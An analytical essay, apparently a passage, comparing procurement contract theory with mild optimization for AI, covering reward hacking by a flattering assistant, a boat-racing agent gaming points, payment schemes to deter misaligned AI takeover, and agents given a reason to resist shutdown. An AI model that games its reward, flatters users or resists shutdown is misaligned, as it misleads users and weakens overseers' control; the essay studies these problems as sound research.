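# Weak contract incentives and mild optimization in AI: how far the analogy holds

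## What incentive power and optimization strength mean

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to serve its interests when the principal cannot observe or write down everything that matters to it. Government purchasing is a standard application. A ministry that orders a bridge or a radar knows less about the cost of the work than the firm building it, and it usually cannot describe in advance every quality it wants. When output is hard to describe, economists often advise the buyer to weaken the contractor's financial incentives.

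Developers of AI systems face a similar-looking problem. They train a system to score well on a measure that omits part of what they want, and a system that scores very well may do so at the expense of the omitted part. Mild optimization is a family of remedies that deliberately make the system pursue the measure less hard than it could. Whether the procurement advice supports mild optimization depends on how far weakening a contractor's incentives resembles weakening an AI system's optimization, so both terms need exact definitions.

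### Who pays for the overrun

Suppose a buyer and a contractor agree on a target cost of 100 and a target profit of 10, but the work costs 120. Under a fixed price, the buyer pays the agreed 110 and the contractor bears the whole overrun. Under full cost reimbursement, the buyer pays the 120 plus the 10 of profit. A 50/50 sharing contract splits the extra 20 equally between them.

| Contract | Incentive power (b) | Buyer pays | Contractor's loss from the overrun | Contractor's final profit |
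|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 1 | 110 | 20 | −10 |
| 50/50 sharing | 0.5 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Full cost reimbursement | 0 | 130 | 0 | 10 |

Incentive power, b, is the share of each unit of cost that the contractor bears (or, where the buyer pays by results, the share of each unit of measured output that the contractor keeps). The contractor also keeps that share of any saving, so at a final cost of 80 it would have gained 20, 10 or nothing. In his Nobel lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, the economist Jean Tirole (2014) writes the contractor's net return as t = a − bC, where C is the cost and a is a fixed fee, and calls the slope b the power of the scheme. In the example, a is 110, 60 and 10.

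US agencies write contracts of the middle kind under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under FAR's *16.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026), the parties negotiate a target cost, a target profit, a price ceiling and a formula for adjusting the profit. An overrun first reduces the contractor's profit and can end in a net loss. For defence purchases, DFARS's *216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026) uses a 50/50 share and a 120 percent ceiling as the starting point. If the ceiling is 120 percent of target cost, the example is exactly at the ceiling, because the buyer pays 120 at a cost of 120. The contractor alone bears any further cost, so b jumps from 0.5 to 1.

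The firm's share of any savings matters because cutting costs takes effort. Effort cost is the agent's own loss from working harder. If the manager's interests match the firm's, a manager who could save 1 at an effort cost of 0.7 will do so under a fixed price, where the firm keeps the whole 1, but not under a 50/50 split, where it keeps 0.5. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, describes a model by Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont in which a manager on full reimbursement makes no effort to cut costs. Under strong incentives, however, the buyer pays rent, which is payment to a contractor above the least it would have accepted, usually because the contractor knows its costs better than the buyer does.

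The procurement advice is to weaken incentives when the output is hard to specify. US law formalizes this in *Subpart 16.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which allows cost reimbursement only when the agency cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price, or when nobody can estimate the costs accurately enough. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) reaches a similar result from a model inspired by private construction, in which buyers do better with cost-plus contracts on more complex projects. Bengt Holmström, who with Paul Milgrom worked out how a strong reward for one task draws effort away from others, said more loosely, in remarks that MIT Sloan reported, that low or no incentives might be best for a task that is hard to measure.

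The advice to use weak incentives has limits even in economics. Tirole warns that a contractor who bears its own costs has a reason to skimp on quality, but the remedy he proposes in the lecture is to monitor quality more closely and keep the incentives strong. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds a distinction from Laffont and Tirole's work. When customers discover a good's quality only after buying it, concern for quality is a reason for weak incentives. When they can see the quality beforehand, sales reflect it, so a regulator can reward sales and still give the firm a strong incentive to cut costs. The advice therefore applies mainly to buyers who have no other signal of quality to reward.

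### Proxy, true objective and base distribution

Suppose someone pastes a weak job application letter into a chat assistant and asks whether it is any good. The developer, who is the principal here, wants a helpful reply, which in this case means a candid one. Helpfulness is the true objective, which is what the principal wants, including anything it did not or could not specify. The developer cannot check helpfulness across millions of conversations, so it trains a reward model to predict which of two replies human raters would prefer and uses that model's score instead. The score is the proxy, the measured or written objective that stands in for the true one.

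Raters tend to like praise. Suppose the reward model learns to score it highly, and the trained assistant then tells nearly everyone that the letter is excellent. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in ways that fail or damage the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), counts flattery and padding among the most common kinds of exploitation. It traces both to compression, since a reward model reduces many things people care about to one number, which still reflects traits such as an agreeable tone. The survey also reports a narrower definition from Skalse and colleagues, which covers only cases where optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. An assistant that pads its replies but still helps more than it did before would not meet this definition.

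The assistant can already answer the question before it is optimized for the proxy. Its base distribution is the range of behaviour it would show at that stage, with the probability of each behaviour. Suppose for simplicity that 80 percent of base replies are candid and 20 percent are flattering, and that a flattering reply scores one point higher. Optimization strength, λ, is how hard the developer pushes the system towards a high score, and so how far its behaviour departs from the base distribution.

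Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure. It is calculated by dividing each outcome's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm of each ratio, and averaging the logarithms with the new probabilities as weights. An unchanged system scores zero. If training makes the assistant flatter half the time, flattering replies have become 2.5 times as likely as before and candid ones 0.625 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.5 × ln 2.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.625, or about 0.22. An assistant that always flatters scores ln 5, about 1.61. One that never flatters scores ln 1.25, also about 0.22. It scores the same as the assistant that flatters half the time because KL divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, regardless of whether the change was for the better.

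### Four settings that change the strength

The most explicit setting is the weight on the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training assistants on ratings, the developer maximizes the reward model's score minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from a reference model, as Wang and colleagues write it. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. Here λ is 1/β, the weight on the score relative to the penalty. The optimal solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by e raised to λ times the reply's score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the example, the share of flattering replies rises from 20 percent at λ = 0 to about 40 percent at λ = 1, 83 percent at λ = 3 and 97 percent at λ = 5. Halving every score has the same effect as halving λ, but it has no effect on a system that simply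 picks the top-scoring option without a penalty.

Best-of-N has a similar effect without changing the model. The system draws N candidate replies from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. The user receives flattery if any candidate flatters, which happens 59 percent of the time for N = 4 and 97 percent for N = 16. If no two candidates tie, the KL divergence from the base distribution is ln N − (N − 1)/N, about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for a thousand, so each equal increase in divergence takes many more draws than the last.

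Length of training is a rougher control. Each update shifts the model a little, so a developer who stops early may end up near the base distribution even with almost no penalty. A long enough run with a penalty should settle around the balance that λ sets, but without a penalty the model can keep drifting towards whatever scores highest. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores go along with real quality early in a run. Later, training pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score stops tracking quality.

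The last setting is the fraction q in a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. A smaller q means stronger optimization: q = 1 returns the base distribution, q = 0.5 gives 40 percent flattery and q = 0.2 gives nothing else. (A satisficer, which accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold, has the threshold as its control.)

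Incentive power is a share, and at b = 1 the contractor faces the full cost of its choices, so a buyer has an obvious place to stop raising it. The scale of λ has no comparable stopping point.

### A score is not a wage

A developer can use the same score to train a model or to select among its outputs. Training on the score adjusts the model's parameters and so changes its dispositions, the things it tends to do. An assistant that learned to flatter in training will still flatter after the developer discards the reward model. Selection at run time, as in best-of-N, leaves the model unchanged, so removing the selection step immediately restores the base distribution. The developer can therefore reduce N at any time, but lowering λ has no effect on a trained assistant until someone trains it again.

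A contractor values money for its own reasons, can bargain over its profit or refuse the job, and weighs that profit against the effort required. Neither an update nor a selection step gives the AI system anything to weigh in this way.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, raise this difficulty with their own comparison. Human agents have their own interests and need a reason to serve someone else's, whereas the designer of an AI agent sets its goal, so in principle the two share it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that the stated reward is the goal that governs the agent's behaviour. Once that reward differs from what people value, human and machine are in effect playing a game with different payoffs, even if the machine does nothing as dramatic as resisting shutdown. The paper calls such systems weakly strategic. This answer seems right,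 but it supports only part of the comparison with contracts, because it establishes a gap between two objectives without identifying a counterpart to payment.

### The analogy as an argument

Set out as an argument, the analogy has three steps:

1. Contracts and reward functions are both incomplete.
2. Strong incentives on an incomplete measure do damage, because the agent gives up what the measure omits to gain more of what it counts.
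3. So AI systems should optimize mildly.

The parallel between incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards is Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's. They hold that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, and they match the reasons economists and lawyers give for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody can think of every contingency | Bounded rationality, which shows up as negative side effects |
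| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design |
| Non-contractibility: an enforcer cannot describe or verify the variable | Non-implementability: the learning problem is unsolved |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on rewards |
| Planned completion by a third party in a dispute | Planned completion by a third party |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding, reward preservation |

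The analogy holds well for the top rows. A contract drafter who never considered hurricanes and a reward designer who never considered vases have made the same kind of omission. The analogy is loosest in the bottom row, as the paper acknowledges, because machines do not negotiate over their reward functions. In place of negotiation, a designer may hide information from a learning system so that it generalizes better (adversarial blinding), or a more advanced system may act to keep its present reward from being rewritten.

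Equal gaps in a contract and a reward need not do equal harm, however. The same paper illustrates this best, with a person who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the person walks around it even though the contract never mentions vases, because courts, reputation, custom and conscience supply the missing term. A robot with the same reward and nothing else knocks the vase over. If anything, this makes an incomplete reward more dangerous than an incomplete contract. It also makes buyers' experience an uncertain guide to AI, because their contractors nearly always fill some of the gaps unasked.

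Both sides of the analogy offer cases that support the claim about damage. In the MIT Sloan account, Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, which paid employees for the number of accounts they created and got fake accounts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and it circled the targets that earned them without finishing the race. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's theory directly to reward hacking. The two anecdotes show that bad measures produce bad behaviour, but they don't show whether weaker pressure on the same measure would have produced less of it, and mild optimization depends on that.

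The step to be tested is the recommendation itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come near it when they suggest that a self-driving car may need a deliberately sub-optimal reward for speed if the reward for cooperative driving is much less reliable. But that changes the balance between two rewards, and a developer could still optimize the new mixture as hard as possible. Mild optimization leaves the reward unchanged and lowers λ. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting optimization power to protect against misspecified objectives, including one by Taylor from 2016, and lists principal-agent economics under a separate heading. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with treating the reward model as a contract and describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework.

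Such a framework cannot justify the recommendation by itself. The economists' results concern agents who dislike effort, often dislike risk, and respond to money, and the effect of lowering b depends on those traits. An AI system has no wage, and the definition of λ doesn't make it averse to effort or risk. A school that pays teachers a fixed salary to stop them from teaching to the test relies on them to keep teaching for reasons other than pay, while a developer who lowers λ relies on the base distribution.

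## Two reasons for weak incentives that do not depend on specification: rents and risk

Two standard models in contract theory recommend incentive power below 1, so that the buyer shares the project's cost with the contractor, even when the buyer can specify the project completely. In one, the buyer wants to avoid paying rent, and in the other, the contractor dislikes risk. Economists' support for weak incentives rests partly on these models, and that part of the support applies to AI only if a developer has rent to save or risk to share.

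### Firms that know their own costs

Laffont and Tirole published the rent model in 1986 and developed it in their 1993 book, *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*. A firm's final cost is C = θ − e, where θ is the firm's type, meaning the project's cost to it before any savings, and e is its effort to cut costs, which costs the firm e²/2. The firm knows θ. The buyer sees only C, so it cannot tell an efficient firm that made little effort from an inefficient one that worked hard. Suppose types are spread evenly from 1 to 2, in millions, on top of a base cost that everyone knows.

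Under a fixed price, every firm raises its effort to the efficient level, e = 1, where the last unit of effort costs as much as it saves. The worst firm ends up with a cost of 1 and an effort cost of 0.5, so it will refuse any price below 1.5. This is the participation constraint, which requires the contract to leave the firm at least as well off as it would be without it. A buyer who wants the project built whatever the firm's type must therefore offer 1.5, even though the best firm would have accepted 0.5. The best firm then earns a rent of 1.

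Lower power reduces this rent because it makes imitating an inefficient firm less profitable. A firm whose θ is 0.1 below another's can reach the same final cost with 0.1 less effort. If the imitated firm works at e = 1, the effort saved is worth about 0.1. If it works at e = 0.77, the saving is only about 0.077, because the last units of effort are less burdensome when total effort is lower. So when the buyer weakens the contract meant for an inefficient firm, it can pay every firm more efficient than that one a little less.

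How far to go depends on what the rent costs the public. Suppose that raising 1 in taxes costs the economy 1.3. Each unit of real cost then has a weight of 1.3, but a unit of rent has a weight of only 0.3, because the firm's owners still have the money. A firm with power b chooses e = b, so one more unit of effort saves 1 and costs the firm b. Raising power for type θ also raises the rent of all the more efficient firms, which make up a share θ − 1 of the total. The best contract balances the two effects:

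1.3 × (1 − b) = 0.3 × (θ − 1), so b = 1 − (0.3/1.3) × (θ − 1)

| Firm's type θ | Power b | Final cost | Rent if every firm gets a fixed price | Rent if power varies by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 (worst) | 0.77 | 1.23 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer can achieve this without knowing any firm's type by offering a menu of contracts. The best firm chooses the fixed price, and the others choose some cost sharing. The average bill falls from 1.50 to about 1.43. Laffont and Tirole reach this result before they introduce quality, for a project that both sides understand completely. The softening is modest, since the worst firm's power would fall to 0.5 only if public funds cost 100 percent extra.

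### Contractors who dislike risk

Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model has no hidden types. The contractor's measured output is its effort e plus luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². The buyer pays a fixed fee plus a share b of output, and effort costs the contractor c·e²/2, so it chooses e = b/c. A contractor with risk aversion r regards its share of the luck as equivalent to a certain loss of r·b²·σ²/2. The buyer has to make up that loss in the fixed fee, or the contractor will not sign. Both sides therefore do best with the b that maximizes expected output minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk:

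b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − b)/c = r·b·σ², and so b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

With r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 1.5, the best power is b = 0.25, which gives an overall gain of 0.125. Under a fixed price (b = 1), the contractor would produce 1 on average at an effort cost of 0.5, but would need another 1.5 to accept the risk, so the deal would lose 1 overall. If the contractor is indifferent to risk (r = 0), the best power is 1 and the gain is 0.5.

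In this model, measured output is exactly what the buyer wants, apart from luck. The US rule that allows cost reimbursement when nobody can estimate the costs accurately fits this argument better than the one about specification. Cost-plus contracts are therefore weaker evidence for the procurement lesson than they look, since buyers have reasons to sign them that are unrelated to omitted qualities.

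### An agent with no wage and no fear of loss

Without a wage to save on, the rent model gives no reason to weaken incentives. A reward model can give a reply 100 points as easily as 1, and the assistant cannot keep or spend them. In the worked example, the weight on rent falls from 0.3 to 0 and b becomes 1 for every type. The participation constraint also disappears, because a model cannot decline a training run. The private-information half of the rent problem may remain, since a model may be capable of more than its developer realizes, just as a firm may have lower costs than its buyer realizes. But private information earns a rent only if the other side has to give up something it would rather keep.

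The risk model doesn't carry over to standard AI training either. Training maximizes the expected score, so a reply that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability counts the same as one that always scores 5. This means that risk aversion, r, is zero, and the formula then gives full-power incentives however noisy the score is. Noise still does harm, because best-of-N favours replies that the reward model happens to overrate, but nobody has to compensate the assistant for bearing risk.

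Neither argument for weak incentives applies to AI, then, but this does not mean that a developer should optimize as hard as possible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a textbook case in which the strongest incentives are ideal. If an agent is risk-neutral and has enough wealth, the principal can in effect sell it the project for a lump sum and let it collect all the returns. An AI system is like that agent in being indifferent to risk. But the buyer of a project collects its actual returns, including everything that no contract mentioned, whereas a developer can give an AI system only the proxy.

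### What risk aversion was preventing

Removing risk aversion also removes a protection against long-shot bets. Unless it is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose, a fixed-price contractor will rarely risk the whole company on such a bet, even at favourable odds, because ruin would hurt it more than a windfall would help. An agent that maximizes an expected score will take the bet whenever doing so raises the expected score.

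Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, starts from an extreme version of this problem. Suppose a misaligned AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. To keep it cooperative, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it might not believe the offer.

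The proposal is to train AI systems to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources, and then to pay them. The recommended target is constant absolute risk aversion, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, the AI's utility from wealth w is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. A 50 percent chance of the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it about $394, that promise is worth slightly more. Spread over time at a 10 percent discount rate, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which may still be less than its work is worth.

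The scheme works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, so it offers no protection against a system that is almost certain to win. Too much risk aversion also backfires, because an overcautious AI would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

This kind of risk aversion changes the shape of the AI's utility function, but the AI still picks whatever maximizes its expected utility, so it is not a mild optimizer. Forethought acknowledges that if such an AI cared directly about human welfare, it might take drastic steps, even driving humanity extinct, to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. The proposal therefore pairs risk aversion with instruction-following rather than with maximizing welfare.

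Putting r back also makes the risk-sharing formula apply again, and its effect depends on the size of the pay. If the earlier values of c and σ² are in single dollars, r = 0.01 gives a power of about 0.99. If they are in thousands of dollars, r becomes 10 and the power falls to about 0.06. If an AI like this has any effort cost, it should get nearly flat pay for large jobs. Forethought's basic deal is close to flat pay, since the AI receives its wage as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious.

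### Training models to avoid gambles

Not all existing language models are indifferent to risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 of them on economic decision tasks and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent fall in its appetite for risk, and prompting did not undo the caution. So for many models, r = 0 is the wrong description of how they choose between gambles. It can still describe training correctly, because a procedure that maximizes the expected score is risk-neutral about that score even if the resulting model would always take the safe $40.

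Whether developers can instil a chosen degree of risk aversion is a separate question. They can train only on small gambles, while the gamble that worries Forethought is enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes and tested it at astronomically high ones. The model chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2 percent of the time before training. The rate rose to about 70 percent after fine-tuning on worked answers, 52 percent after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 39 percent when the researchers instead adjusted the model's internal activations.

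That is a large shift across 98 orders of magnitude, but, as Zhang and colleagues say, a model that fails to cooperate in 30 percent of cases is not a failsafe. In a forum discussion of the proposal, *Risk averse AIs*, one commenter doubted that anything like current techniques could make risk aversion carry over to superintelligence. A proponent replied that they were also unsure, but thought the chances high enough to justify trying.

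In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model risk-averse by describing a character instead of training it repeatedly on answers. They wrote short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the target utility function. One copy of the model, the teacher, had these statements in its prompt. A second copy, without them, was trained on open-ended decisions to match the teacher's probabilities. They left menus of numbered gambles out of this training so that the test format would be new.

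One test item gives the model a bank balance of $70,000 and two options. The first has an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing everything. The second has a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000 and a 22 percent chance of losing everything. The average gain is about $14,000 from the first and $679,000 from the second, but the target agent takes the first because, at these stakes, its choice depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything.

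On the standard menus, two Gemma models learned to display the character almost as well as their teachers, while two Qwen models learned it much less well. When the format changed, for instance when the decision was buried in a longer piece of work, the order reversed. The best Qwen students chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, against 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the menus, while on Gemma the direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. In a set of close calls, it turned down every gamble it should have taken.

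All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could undermine the payment scheme. For work that is hard to judge, such as alignment research, Forethought suggests paying the AI years later, once somebody can evaluate the results. At a 10 percent discount rate, a five-year delay raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633. At 50 percent, it would be roughly $3,000. These amounts are still affordable, but they rise quickly as the AI becomes more impatient, and an AI that cared only about the near future could not be hired this way.

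Every choice in Dhoot and colleagues' tests was hypothetical. A model that picks the cautious answer about an imaginary bank account might behave differently with money it could spend, so Forethought recommends running real lotteries in training and letting the AI use its winnings.

Researchers also use "risk-averse" for training that concentrates on the worst-scoring outputs rather than on the average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier method by Chaudhary and colleagues that does this at one fixed level of caution, and proposes a single model whose level users can adjust after training. Unlike a preference about bank balances, this changes how training treats the score, but it cannot help if the score is wrong. If the chat assistant's reward model scores flattery above candour, the worst-scoring replies are the candid ones, so this training would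 make them rarer.

### Promising a model a bonus

If language models responded to promised rewards as employees do, the wage would return in some form even though nobody had designed it. Su (2026) tested this in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* on 60 office tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a meeting slot or planning a sequence of jobs. In half of the 240 runs, Su added a statement to the prompt that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Su also varied the resources. Some runs used one fixed small model. In the others, the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and every task allowed one retry.

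With fixed resources, the agents succeeded on 90 percent of tasks under neutral wording and 87 percent under the bonus wording, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.62). With the extra resources, they succeeded on every task under both wordings. Su concludes that allocating resources is an incentive but words are not.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the test was weak. The agents nearly always succeeded on three of the four kinds of task, so a bonus could make a visible difference only on the 15 scheduling tasks, where they succeeded 60 percent of the time without a promised bonus and 53 percent with one. The second half does not follow, because a stronger model with a second attempt will solve more problems whether or not it wants anything.

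The experiment also paid no bonuses. Su writes that "we cannot pay a language model", and the experiment did not test whether a model would work harder for money it could spend. Su's accompanying simulation does include an agent that responds to bonuses, because Su put them in its utility function. That agent is risk-neutral. Su remarks that risk aversion would make variable pay more expensive and strengthen the case for a fixed base, which is an informal statement of Holmström and Milgrom's result.

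### How rents could return

Forethought's scheme would deliberately create a participation constraint. Humans who rely on payment to keep an AI cooperative have to offer it at least as much as it expects from rebelling. They would also pay rent, because they cannot observe how risk-averse the AI is or how far it trusts them. Forethought advises paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly to allow for misjudging either.

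This rent is trivial if the AI is risk-averse. At 100 times the minimum, it comes to about $10 a day, too little to be worth recovering by weakening any incentive. But it could be ruinous if the AI is risk-neutral. Suppose humans want the AI to complete safety research that would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 percent. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2 percent of the universe for the work, while the risk-averse one would demand $1.99.

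None of this strictly requires a wage, since an AI that wants resources already has something to gain or lose. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from humans. If humans would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, their threat to punish is credible and the AI is better off buying. The argument is purely theoretical and assumes the AI is too weak to escape punishment.

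Persistent agents are a nearer prospect. Su argues that the threat of losing its identity, memory and budget can hold such an agent to a high standard, even when checks on its work are patchy. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) puts similar terms into an experimental prompt. Each model instance earns credits for tasks, pays 10 credits a round for its computing, and faces permanent shutdown if its balance falls below zero. If a model came to value its balance, its developer would face a version of the employer's problem, including a worker who gains from hiding what it can do. Su also warns that an agent with something to lose from termination has a reason to resist it, a risk that lowering λ alone does not create.

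Rents already exist one level above the model, at the company that sells the AI service. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends paying AI agents for performance and tying prices more closely to evaluation, but for now the payment goes to the vendor. The vendor has costs that the customer cannot see and can refuse a bad contract. When it charges by the token, it may also be tempted to supply a different model from the one the customer would want, and Su cites work by Saig and colleagues on contracts that remove this temptation. Laffont and Tirole's analysis applies to the vendor much as it does to a bridge builder. A customer who follows it will lower the vendor's b, but this does not change the λ that the vendor set for the model.

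## How a strong incentive on one task harms another

Rent and risk aversion give a buyer reasons to weaken incentives even when it can measure everything it wants. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, found another reason, which arises when the buyer cannot measure some of what it wants and applies even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Of the classical arguments for weak incentives, this is the closest to the problem of a misspecified reward.

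Holmström and Milgrom use home remodelling as one example. The homeowner cares about when the builder finishes, which is easy to check, but also about courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are much harder to measure. Delays are common and disruptive, yet remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Commercial construction contracts often do, and Holmström and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

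In their model, the builder has one stock of attention to divide between speed and detail, and an hour spent on either is equally tiring. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. With no bonus, the builder has no reason to favour speed over detail and divides the hours as the homeowner asks. But any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on speed. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, the best bonus is zero.

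### A worked example

The builder switches completely because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes and the builder takes no particular pride in either. A softer version makes the trade-off gradual. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an agent chooses effort e1 on a measured task and e2 on an unmeasured one to maximize

b × e1 + s × e2 − ½(e1² + e2²) − γ × e1 × e2

Here b is incentive power, as before, and s is the agent's own concern for the unmeasured task, such as a builder's pride in neat joints. The last term, γ, is how far the tasks compete. If γ is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more tiring.

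The agent raises e2 until another unit would cost more than it is worth to the agent, which gives e2 = s − γ × e1. So each extra unit of measured effort removes γ units of unmeasured effort. The buyer values the result at e1 + v × e2. Losing a unit of e2 costs the buyer v but saves effort that would have cost the agent s, so the net loss is v − s. The best power allows for this loss:

b = 1 − γ × (v − s)

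With γ = 0.5, v = 1.5 and s = 0.5, the best power is 0.5. The surplus in the table is the buyer's value minus the cost of effort.

| Contract | Measured effort e1 | Unmeasured effort e2 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay (b = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Half power (b = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Full power (b = 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ideal, if the buyer could measure both tasks | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

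Even flat pay does better than full power here. (Holmström and Milgrom also count the agent's satisfaction as part of the surplus, which would lower the best power to 0.25.) Half power is still far from ideal, because it produces the right amount of measured work but only a quarter of the unmeasured work the buyer would want.

Holmström and Milgrom therefore treat weak pay as one remedy among several. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive on the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. It can forbid competing activities, as when a firm stops its salespeople from selling other firms' products. Or it can give the agent a stake in the result. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants' long-term value, keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned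 restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. In the example, such a stake would raise s and, with it, the best b.

### When the advice reverses

The recommendation depends on the sign of γ. When γ is negative, the tasks help each other, as they might for a teacher who finds it easier to teach creative thinking to pupils who have mastered the basics. With γ = −0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the best power is 1.5, so the buyer should pay the agent more than the measured work is worth. The surplus is then 2.67, compared with 2.50 at full power and 2.00 at half power. A buyer who weakened the incentive because it could not measure everything would get less effort on both tasks.

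The recommendation also depends on s. If s is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the formula gives a power of 0.4 and a surplus of 0.45, which is less than the 0.50 available at full power. The formula misses the better contract because it considers only contracts under which the agent does some of both tasks. If s is zero, the agent does no unmeasured work at any power, and lower power only reduces the measured work. In this example, the buyer should use full power when s is below about 0.35, rather than weaken pay to protect the unmeasured task. Holmström and Milgrom point out that in most models with a single task, the effort an agent would make without incentive pay doesn't affect the best contract, but with several tasks it can matter a great deal.

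### Distorted measures and costly quality

George Baker's work shows that an imperfect measure can justify weak incentives even if tasks don't compete. In his 1992 model, as Holmström and Milgrom describe it, such a measure leads the agent to put effort in the wrong places, and the employer responds by weakening the incentive. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. Risk is the noise that makes variable pay unattractive to a cautious agent. Distortion is a mismatch between actions that raise the measure and actions that create value.

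A small example in the spirit of Baker's model shows distortion without competition between tasks. A consultant can do analysis, which the client values, or add pages of padding, which are worthless to the client. The measure counts both equally, and each costs half the square of the effort put into it. With power b, the consultant puts b into each, so the client gets value b at a total effort cost of b². The surplus, b − b², is 0.25 at half power and zero at full power. Padding wastes effort but doesn't reduce the analysis, so the case for lower power disappears if the waste costs nobody anything.

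Laffont and Tirole's 1991 work on unverifiable quality relies on a different cost. Suppose better materials would add 1 to a contractor's bill, and the contractor expects the resulting reputation to bring in 0.6 of future profit. Under a fixed price, the contractor pays the whole 1, so it chooses the cheaper materials. Under a 50/50 split, it pays only 0.5, so the better materials are worth buying. Holmström and Milgrom credit this work with helping to explain cost-plus contracts. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a training penalty on computation. A model that loses points for every token it generates has an incentive to skip checking its work, and a smaller penalty weakens that incentive. That would be a reason to reduce the penalty on computation, but not to weaken optimization in general.

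### A field test in Chinese factories

Economists have found it hard to show the multitask trade-off in practice, partly because managers can often see quality even when they do not pay for it. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) looked for work where managers could not see quality. In five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian, workers packed clocks, alarms and GPS devices or assembled simple clock parts. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of it, and they did not record who had made a faulty unit. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and trace it to its maker.

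After a baseline period, half of the workers received a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Across 126 workers and 2,272 hourly observations, the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent compared with the letter and raised the defect rate by 72.4 percent. The result depended heavily on how the factory normally paid its workers:

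| Usual pay | Change in output with the bonus | Change in defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |

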